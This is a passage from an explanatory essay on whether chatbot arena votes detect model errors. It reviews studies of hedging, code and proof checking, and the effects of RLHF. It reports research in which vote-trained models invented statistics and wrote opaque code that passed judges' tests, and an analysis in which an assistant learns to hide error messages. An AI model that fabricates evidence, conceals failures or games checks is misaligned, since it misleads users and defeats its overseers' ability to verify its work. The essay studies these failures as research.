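If everything else is equal, the 63% for severe errors corresponds to a dc of about 0.26, and the 52% for moderate errors corresponds to about 0.05. Visitors voted as if about a quarter of them had noticed a severe error and cared about it.

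Both columns depend on GPT-4-Turbo's ability to find errors. Four of the researchers checked its work and agreed with 85% of the errors it reported. The study left out answers that the model marked as ones it couldn't assess, which were probably harder for visitors too. Mislabelled errors would move the voters' figures towards 50%, so errors may count against an answer more than those figures indicate. GPT-4-Turbo's own column has a different bias, because the model both labelled the errors and picked the winners. Any factual mistake it made in both tasks could count as agreement.

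Visitors also disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Admitting limits was among their three least-liked traits in all nine groups of conversations that Li and colleagues highlight, and they disliked it especially strongly in small talk and unsafe requests. Chatbots of that period often declined such requests by explaining what an AI could not do, so visitors may have objected to getting no help. They might have reacted differently to a model that answered but said it was only fairly sure.

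### When confidence is good evidence

A reader who can't check a claim can still ask how likely its source is to be right, and tone is one clue. Following that clue is sensible if the speakers are calibrated, which means that their confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose that when such speakers say they are certain they are right 90% of the time, and when they say "I think" they are right 60% of the time. If two of them contradict each other, exactly one is right and their errors are independent, the certain one is right with probability

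(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

A voter who knew nothing about the subject could therefore pick the correct answer in 86% of such pairs just by choosing the more confident speaker. This calculation holds only if the speakers state their doubts.

A language model's internal probabilities give some indication of when its answers are likely to be right, but this information doesn't always reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this with 301 Prolific participants. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from the internal probabilities, which users don't see.

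The researchers scored the models' internal confidence and the participants' estimates by how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59, so most of the models' information about their own reliability did not reach them.

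Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the length of the explanation and its opening words, which were "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer with its statement of confidence. Yet they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare answers, which the researchers treat as no real change. Arena voters may therefore prefer longer answers partly because they take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge.

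The opening words strongly affected trust, whether or not they matched the model's internal confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the words happened to match, readers were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This is the best evidence here that confidence can be a useful cue, although it comes from sorting existing ratings, not from a new group of readers. But in the multiple-choice experiments, better-matched wording didn't make the answers participants gave after seeing the model's more accurate. Participants could tell that the model might be wrong but didn't know enough to correct it. In an arena battle, another answer is already on the screen, so knowing which one to doubt might be enough to pick the better one.

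### When it misleads

The rule helps little if models rarely hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five recent open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing, and recorded whether the answers contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones.

These figures allow an estimate of how much tone alone could help a voter. If a correct and a wrong answer were drawn independently from this collection, both would be hedged or both unhedged about 70% of the time, so tone would not help the voter choose. In the other 30%, the unhedged answer would be correct about 72% of the time. A voter who chose the unhedged answer whenever only one was hedged, and otherwise guessed at random, would be right in about 57% of mixed pairs. Choosing the more confident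 answer is therefore slightly better than guessing with these models, because hedges are informative but too rare to help more. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) similarly found that models' stated confidence rises with their accuracy but is biased.

The rule can do harm when something other than knowledge sets the tone. Hosking and colleagues instructed the models, without the workers seeing it, to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or assertively and persuasively. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

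| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers reported the fewest. The workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

The researchers marked only about 60 answers in each tone, so their three percentages are based on roughly 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, and the rise from ordinary to assertive could easily be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing and could recognize the tone of each answer. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which would explain why they contained fewer errors. None of this explains why the workers so rarely found errors in the assertive answers. Separate groups of workers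 rated quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68, though this may be because better answers sound more assured.

Even if each model is less accurate when it hedges, tone can mislead a voter who is comparing two different models. For example, a cautious model might be right 95% of the time when it sounds sure and 80% when it hedges, while a bold model might be right 70% of the time when it sounds sure and 40% when it hedges. If the cautious model hedges, the bold one sounds sure, and exactly one of them is right, the hedged answer is correct 63% of the time. A person who knew both models would learn to discount the bold one. Arena's visitors can't do this during a battle because the site hides the models' names.

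Honest hedges also reduce support for correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a joint task in which hedges generated from a model's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. The sample is tiny, but any model that hedges imperfectly would have this problem. If a model adds "I'm not certain" to the correct answer "Rhea" and its opponent states "Iapetus" without a hedge, the difference in confidence, which usually helps voters, would favor the wrong moon.

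People also don't seem to rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes declines to answer, although a model that declines when its confidence is low should be more reliable on the questions it does answer. Nahar and colleagues found that participants who had seen refusals rated the system's other answers no higher for accuracy than participants who had seen none did. The refusals were not a sign of greater accuracy in that experiment, since half of the answers were wrong in every group, but participants could not have known this at the start.

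A soft tone can even hide a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models, including GPT-5.5, handle false statements that users mention while asking for something else. The models objected in 65% of replies, but often indirectly, and 29% of all replies mixed objection with praise or agreement. In a study with 300 crowd workers, some replies that contained a correction came across as neutral or as agreeing with the user. A visitor who asks for reading about Iapetus and mistakenly calls it "Saturn's second-largest moon" might therefore be corrected without realising it.

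AI judges penalise hedging too. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored confident and hedged versions of job-interview answers, and each scored the hedged versions 0.4 to 1.3 points lower on average. Replacing the crowd with an AI judge might therefore not remove the advantage of sounding sure.

### Paid participants and volunteers

Paid experiments can show that changing an answer's tone or length changes how people judge it, because the researchers decide who sees which version. They can also show that people miss errors they have been asked to find. But they can't establish how often Arena's visitors do the same, since those visitors choose the subject, write the prompt and may want to use the answer.

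These differences could work in either direction. Someone who plans to act on an answer has more reason to check it than a crowd worker does, but may have asked because they know nothing about the subject. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose differently when they raise the topic themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the short-answer experiments not to look anything up. The experiments are therefore a good model of arena visitors who don't check answers, but they don't measure how many visitors that describes. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than a chatbot's natural mistakes. A visitor would probably notice that "Floga" is wrong, but today's models seldom make errors that obvious.

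Pay doesn't guarantee attention, either. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) describes spending almost £800 on crowd workers to evaluate summaries. The workers were screened and offered a bonus for passing a simple attention check, but only 24% passed. Workers did much better on the check by Hosking and colleagues, which suggests that the quality of paid judgements depends heavily on the task. A low detection rate in one experiment may therefore partly reflect tired or hurried workers.

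An assigned task can also change what people value. Hosking and colleagues had one group check answers for a list of errors before giving an overall score, while another group gave only the score. The first group's overall scores matched the marked errors more closely. Arena's visitors vote without such a list, so an experiment that used one could make them look more attentive to errors than they are, even if its participants had the same knowledge and motivation.

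## Judging code and mathematics at the edge of one's competence

Most participants in the experiments with planted errors had no special knowledge of the subject. Programmers are better able to find errors in code, because they know the language and can run the program. Mathematicians can follow a proof line by line. Both groups still miss errors, especially when a problem lies just outside what they know.

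### Programmers who ran the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They used the free version then available, which ran on GPT-3.5, a model since replaced. By their count, 52% of the answers contained incorrect information, and 77% were wordier than the human answers.

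Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT answers with human ones, in a total of 56 pairs. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. The 77% doesn't show that they favoured wrong answers, because people who ignored correctness would have produced a similar figure if about three quarters of the ChatGPT answers in the comparison were wrong. Participants failed to recognise 39% of the wrong answers, which is a more useful figure.

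Ten of the twelve programmers said correctness was the main reason for their preferences, seven looked things up online, and all twelve tested code from at least one answer. When they missed an error, seven blamed ChatGPT's logical, easy-to-read explanations and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in the topic and missed errors, but with twelve people they could have detected only a large effect. Participants often missed errors when verifying an answer took a lot of work, such as reading long documentation.

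### A function that works three years in four

Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone tries. Suppose a visitor asks for a Python function that charges for part of a year's insurance, counting both the first and the last day, and gets this answer:

```python
def premium_due(annual_premium, first_day, last_day):
    """Charge for cover from first_day to last_day, both included."""
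    days = (last_day - first_day).days + 1
    return round(annual_premium * days / 365, 2)
```

In a few seconds, a reader sees clear names, a description that matches the request and a sensible formula. The "+ 1" avoids a common mistake, because subtracting one date from another leaves out one of the days. The obvious test is a full year, and with an annual premium of $730, the function correctly gives $730 for 2027.

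For 2028, a leap year, it charges $732. Anyone can see that a year's cover shouldn't cost more than the annual premium, so a visitor who thinks to try a leap year can spot the error in a single run.

Now suppose another model adds a line that caps the charge at the annual premium. The 2028 test passes, but the function still charges $146.00 for the first 73 days of that year. An insurer whose contracts divide by the actual number of days in the year would charge $145.60. The visitor could run the function a hundred times without noticing the difference, because $146.00 looks plausible and they have no correct figure to compare it with. Only someone who knows the contract's convention can tell whether $146.00 is wrong, since it is correct if the contract specifies 365 days.

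AI reviewers can miss errors of this kind too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions, including a mishandled leap-year rule and an insurance premium divided by a fixed 365 days. The premium bug was one of several that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade. Across a panel of four AI models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was.

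### Developers' choices and test results

A larger study, *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), compared the choices of 18 software developers with automatic checks. The developers judged pairs of programs in which one was better by a measurable standard. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The shares below are calculated from the published scores, which count an undecided verdict as half right.

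| Why one program was better | Majority chose it | Undecided | Majority chose the other | Average time per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It passed the tests | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 6.8 minutes |
| It ran more efficiently | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | About 9 minutes |
| It had no known security flaw | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% | About 9 minutes |

When the majority of developers named a winner on correctness, they were right 93% of the time. Arena's mathematics voters chose the correct answer in 74% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, but each vote came from one person, who may have spent only seconds on it. The developers' work cost an estimated $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage.

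The design may also have helped them. People wrote all the correct programs and language models wrote all the wrong ones, so a difference in style could have revealed which programs were correct. Arena's visitors see the comments in code, but Liu and colleagues removed them by default because comments can make faulty code sound right. When they left the comments in, the accuracy of two AI judges they had trained fell from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3% on correctness.

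When the same developers compared the security of a safe program and a vulnerable one, they mostly saw no difference, yet none of them reported low confidence. The flaws were detectable, since several language models of the time picked the safer program more than 95% of the time. Missing a flaw does little harm when a developer is free to declare a tie, but a visitor who misses it and still picks a winner will choose on some other basis, such as how tidy the code looks.

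Some arenas run the code for the voter. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a site that shows both programs' output next to their code and lets visitors edit the programs and try them out. They argue that people often misjudge code they have only read. In one of their examples, two programs for an image gallery look equally reasonable as text, but only one produces a good page. The site recorded more than 14,000 conversations and ranked ten models on 4,731 votes.

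Most AI judges agreed more closely with the human votes when shown the programs' results. It is unknown whether seeing the results also makes people vote more accurately, because the ranking used only votes on code that had been run and had no comparison group of voters who only read the code. Seeing the output could also lead voters to give more weight to presentation, since visitors notice a web page's appearance first.

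People also want more from code than correct results. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested 31 models on whether their code worked and whether it followed additional instructions. A score that combined both measures matched human preferences better than either measure alone. A vote for a program that fails a test may therefore come from someone who noticed the failure but cared more about another requirement.

### Proofs that look right

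Unlike code, a proof cannot be run and judged by its output. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, asked volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The study took place in April 2023, so it too covers models that are now outdated. Participants rated 261 responses from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness.

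Participants' ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but some responses scored high on one and low on the other. One GPT-4 response got a 2 for correctness, which meant multiple critical errors, and a 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and included a theorem the proof needed. Other responses were entirely correct but so long-winded that participants found them only moderately helpful.

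Since the same person gave both ratings, the correlation shows that people found a response helpful when they believed it was correct. Someone who missed an error could have rated the response highly on both scales. Before each problem, participants said how confident they were of solving it alone, and some who had doubts did rate wrong responses "completely correct". This confidence concerns the particular problem and may not match academic rank, because a professor can be unsure about an exercise from another field.

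The preprint by Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gives three examples of mistakes, with comments from the number theorist William Hart. In one, the model's output gave the degree of a polynomial as n when it was clearly n + 1. In another, the output equated a matrix with its own transpose, which isn't necessarily correct. Three examples don't establish a rate, but someone who knew the material could catch these mistakes by checking the line. One participant later admitted that they were often too lazy to check long responses, and that they had discovered only in a final review that a formula from the model was false.

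Hart also describes an algebra slip by GPT-4 that a person might overlook. The task was to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no solutions in whole numbers when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly worked out that aⁿ has the form 1 + 2kn + 4s, but then wrote

1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ

and so lost the other 1 from the original equation. The left side is now odd and the right side even, which looks like exactly the contradiction the proof needs. With the missing 1 restored, both sides are even and the contradiction disappears. The theorem itself is true, so a reader can't detect the slip by checking the conclusion.

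People assigned to grade proofs do better. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders were 90.4% accurate at marking AI-written proofs correct or incorrect, measured on proofs that two people had graded. GPT-5 scored 89.3% on a separate set of 292 proofs.

*RMA* (2026) assigned at least three mathematicians from the relevant field to each research-level problem. They didn't know which system had written a solution, and they could mark it inconclusive if they couldn't establish whether a specialised claim was true. A solution counted as correct only if all of them accepted it. Arena has no "I can't tell" button, so a visitor who can't judge the answers has to guess, choose a tie or leave without voting.

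### Expertise, time and tools

None of these studies varied expertise, time and tools separately, so they can't show how much each contributes to the detection rate. They do suggest that the effect of each depends on the others.

The developers' results show how narrow expertise can be. The same 18 people usually identified the program that passed the tests but rarely the one that was secure. General programming experience didn't help them much with security, which has its own body of knowledge. They also spent about a third longer judging security than correctness. People naturally spend longer on harder questions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, but it does suggest that extra time is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

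Tools help most when someone has already worked out what the right result should be. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who wrote prompts for an AI model to turn into code. If the code passed hidden tests, the software usually replaced it with a version with a small bug, such as a sorting loop that started at the wrong position. The students then saw which test had failed. They were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt. Because the students already knew from the tests that something was wrong, the study measures how well they repaired errors, not how many they would have noticed unaided.

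Tools can also catch what specialists miss. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how researchers translated 50 theorems by hand into a form that proof-checking software can read, and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. These human errors show that a proof checker has the same limitation as a test run. It can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

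A more specific check can also find more errors. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 18 AI-written proofs as wrong on a first pass, and a second audit that looked only for geometric inconsistencies flagged 11 more. Two experts confirmed errors in 26 of the 29 flagged proofs, and the other three were correct.

To see how the three causes might combine, suppose that half of all visitors take the time to run a program, 60% of those try an input that exposes the error, and 70% of those recognise the output as wrong. Then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%, of visitors would detect the error. If every visitor took the time, 42% would. But hardly anyone outside the insurance trade would recognise the 73-day charge as wrong, so the last factor would be close to zero, and more time or test runs would barely help.

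An experiment could measure some of this directly by giving programmers the same mixed pairs, randomly assigning each programmer one minute or ten, and letting only half of the programmers run the code.

### When better models leave subtler errors

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to find. The GPT-3.5 answers that Kabir and colleagues studied included a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10. Most programmers would see that problem without running the code, but later models seldom make such obvious mistakes.

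Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Readers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 76 in all. A newer model makes 8 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and the same readers catch about 9 of them. Their detection rate has fallen from 76% to 51%, although they are as careful as before. But they miss about 9 errors instead of 24, so the newer model is safer to rely on, even though a vote on one of its mistakes is weaker evidence of which answer is correct.

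*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) draws a similar distinction in AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model invented birds and fish in its comments on a table about dogs and cats, which a student would probably notice. Other feedback explained a concept wrongly but convincingly. The researchers expected these convincing errors to do more lasting damage but didn't measure their effect on students.

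In research mathematics, models' remaining errors are mostly in the reasoning. For *IMProofBench* (2025), the mathematicians who wrote the questions classified the mistakes in models' answers. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common, appearing in 40% of responses from Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Every other kind of error appeared in well under 20%. Most models knew the background needed to understand the problems, so a reader who judged their proofs by the terminology would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

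People also have less reason to check a model that is usually right. Pădurean and colleagues planted bugs in their students' code partly because current models solve most beginners' exercises correctly, which gives students little incentive to read the code. If checking an answer takes 6.8 minutes, the developers' average for a pair of programs, and 52% of answers are wrong, a person who recognises every error will find one about every 13 minutes. If 2% are wrong, finding one takes 5 hours and 40 minutes on average. Few unpaid visitors would keep checking for that long, even if training on votes did not make the remaining errors more convincing.

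Even experts can't rely on a single reading of work at the frontier of their field. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of the proofs in OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. The audit cites several grounds for confidence: software had checked formal versions of the proofs, mathematicians had reconstructed some of the arguments, and other researchers had built on the results. It also counts public correction as part of the process, because the reviewers can make mistakes too.

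## What training on such votes does to a model

A chatbot trained on votes can win more of them by being right more often or by making mistakes that are harder for voters to notice.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested which of these happens. They trained small language models with standard RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

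### More approval, about the same accuracy

The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already established which option was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

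Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on 38,716 preference labels from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of reading question. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people checked programs. Because people in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle.

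Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

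| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. After the second kind of reading training, the judges did worse than chance.

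The first two columns of figures also give a rough idea of where the extra approval went. A judge can make an error by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. Suppose accuracy stayed exactly the same. Let x be the increase in accepted wrong answers and y the increase in accepted correct answers, both as percentages of all answers. For the model trained on Arena votes,

x + y = 9.4 (extra approval)

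x − y = 7.4 (extra errors)

so x is 8.4 and y is 1.0. About nine-tenths of the extra approval went to wrong answers. In programming, practically all of it did. With the other reading reward, judges accepted more wrong answers (up 10.8 points) and fewer correct ones (down 4.8). Each point of real improvement in accuracy would lower x by half a point, so a small improvement wouldn't change the picture.

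Judges caught at most 53% of the reading model's errors before it trained on Arena votes and 30% afterwards. Arena's visitors compare two answers instead of judging one, so these rates may not apply to Arena votes. If they did, and only 20% of the voters who missed an error chose the correct answer, the correct answer's share of the votes would fall from 63% to 44%. A reward model fitted to the new votes would then score the wrong answer higher. Each round of voting and training could therefore make the labels worse.

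More than 70% of the reading judges made more errors after each kind of training, as did 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain it either.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The original model defended the wrong option with a loose argument about publishers saving money. The trained model defended the same option with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a claimed gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. A judge accepted the answer because of the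 statistics.

The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong option, which could fool even a judge who looked for the evidence. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, a switch that judges easily noticed. The trained model's reasoning errors were subtler, such as claiming without good grounds that one event caused another.

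Training changed the model's programs in a similar way. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. But the original program was neatly divided into parts, and judges could find the error in one of them by reading. The trained model's program was full of tangled loops and conditions, so the judges relied on their own tests, and it passed them all.

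The trained programming model also made fewer of the errors that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Better models can also leave subtler errors, but they make fewer errors overall. In this experiment, the number of errors stayed about the same, while judges caught fewer of them.

If judges catch inconsistent arguments but miss invented statistics, training will make inconsistent arguments rarer and invented statistics more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended" sophistry because the developers don't ask for it.

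### What the experiment can't settle

The programming result follows partly from the study's design. The researchers trained the model to pass easy tests, so it isn't surprising that it learned to pass the easy tests that judges wrote. Wen and colleagues defend using easy tests in place of judges' verdicts by pointing out that the two had a correlation of 0.59. That is nearly as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the judges and the full set of tests (0.49). But the reading result is the better guide to what Arena votes do, because the reward model in that experiment learned from actual votes.

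The judges had only three minutes, and most people would need about fifteen to read a 5,000-token passage, so they could check only part of it. With more time they would probably have caught more errors, though few arena visitors spend fifteen minutes on an answer either. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and are now old. Today's leading models would get far more of these questions right, so they would have fewer wrong answers to defend, but they can also defend a wrong answer much better.

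To check whether the flawed reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for a correct option or a program that passed every test. They had judges look at 160 of the questions again. This time accuracy rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed rewards. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the perfect reward gave no credit for a good explanation, so the arguments were often unconvincing and judges tended to say they were unsure. A model trained only to be right could therefore lose votes to a less accurate one that explains itself better.

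The developers might not notice the problem, since they are human judges too. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs in this experiment.

### When judges see only part of what matters

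There is also a mathematical argument for expecting this result, from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024). It assumes a judge who can't see everything a model did. The judge considers what the model might have done and gives feedback based on the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. Standard RLHF treats this feedback as though the judge had seen everything. With unlimited feedback, it therefore favours the behaviour that looks best to the judge, which may not be the best behaviour.

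Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software for a user. If the installation fails, the assistant can show the error message or hide it. A user who sees no message doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

In this invented example, a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and half of all attempts succeed. Showing errors is worth (10 − 5)/2 = 2.5 on average and hiding them (10 − 6)/2 = 2.0, so the user is better off seeing them. But if the user sees no error message and thinks there is only a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, the silence looks like an outcome worth 0.2 × −6 = −1.2.

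| | Showing errors | Hiding errors |
|---|---|---|
| True average value | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| How it looks if the user suspects hiding 20% of the time | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| How it looks if the user suspects hiding 90% of the time | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Training on the trusting user's feedback would teach the assistant to hide its errors, and it would learn to show them only from a user whose suspicion exceeded 83%. Lang and colleagues ran a small simulation of their own version, and the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the predicted point.

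Training on such votes can lead to deceptive inflation, in which the model wins more approval and the judge overestimates its work more. Suspicious judges can cause a different problem, overjustification, in which the model does worse work to make it look less doubtful. For example, if a user doubts that a silent installation succeeded, training may favour a long log that the user would rather not read.

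Lang and colleagues compare a behaviour that is best according to the feedback but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not according to the feedback. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the judge sees, the first behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the second. The result also covers methods that train the chatbot directly on the labels without a separate reward model.

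An arena visitor can read both answers but may not know whether they are true. If visitors usually assume that details they can't check are true, training will favour such details, including false ones. If they distrust short answers, it will favour padding, even around a correct answer such as "Rhea". The theorem doesn't establish how large either effect would be, which depends on what the visitors believe and how far the developer pushes the training.

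More votes wouldn't necessarily help, even if the developer knew exactly what the judges could see. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide an error, so feedback can't reveal how the user would value the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the judge's limited view. It found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors.

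The two averages would agree if the judge knew precisely how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it is even less realistic on Arena, where visitors don't know which model they are judging.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

The experiment by Wen and colleagues covers the whole process from labels to trained model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked at the reward model itself. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and added a line giving a random confidence score from 0 to 10, regardless of the answer's quality.

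The reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher reward when it came with a score of 7 to 10 than when it came with a score of 0 to 3, whether it was the better or the worse answer in the original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better one had the low score, they picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores. A reward model with this bias would prefer a copy of the Iapetus answer that claimed a confidence of 9 to one that claimed 2, although the lower figure would be more honest.

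Leng and colleagues also found that models stated higher confidence after RLHF. On a test of common-sense questions, the original models' confidence scores were spread across the scale, while the trained models' scores clustered near the top.

Their calibration results are mixed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their own figures for Llama3-8B, one of their two models, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons (six tests, each with two ways of asking the questions). The changes in the other model, Mistral-7B, were mostly small.

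A test on school mathematics problems shows how calibration can improve without the model becoming less confident. When Llama3-8B wrote out its reasoning, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its calibration error from 44 points to 26. Accuracy plus calibration error gives the highest possible average confidence, which was 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. The model may have been almost certain of every answer both times, with the error falling because more answers were correct. Its confidence also barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 before training and 0.52 after, where 0.5 is guessing.

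To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. They also tried a second method, which adjusted the reward during RLHF without changing the reward model. Both methods generally reduced calibration error without much effect on accuracy. With the second method, the error on the school mathematics problems fell to 15 points, but the score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose only to 0.56, so a reader would still learn little from the stated confidence on any one problem.

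Neither correction requires knowing which answers are true, which makes them easy to use but limits how much they can help when voters can't check the answers. If most voters chose Iapetus, the first method would train the reward model to score that answer higher when it is stated with high confidence. The method can stop a reward model from rewarding confidence for its own sake, but the model would still reward confidence in popular answers, even false ones.

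### Training on Arena data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a more direct test of how Arena data affects a model. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. The team gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model the same amount of further training on example conversations, varying only the share that came from Arena battles. They then had GPT-4o pick winners between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

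| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the benefits of Arena data don't extend beyond Arena to general ability.

Arena fairly objected that the experiment doesn't support a claim about its leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that model rankings on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with those on Arena, but human voters still might not rate a model trained on Arena data as highly as GPT-4o did.

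GPT-4o's judgments are a particular concern because they can change with an answer's format or length. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* describes a study in which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers looked and checked whether the judge's choice changed. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. In separate tests, changing the length reversed 36.6% of its choices. If the Arena examples taught the Cohere model to write longer answers with more lists, some of the higher win rate could come from length and layout.

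The experiment also differs from RLHF because the models learned from examples, without a reward model that pushed them towards whatever wins votes. Part of the gain may come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, which would be a real improvement for those visitors. The small drop in MMLU scores isn't evidence that the models gave more wrong answers on Arena-Hard, because the judge compared whole answers and didn't count mistakes.

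### Choosing among private versions

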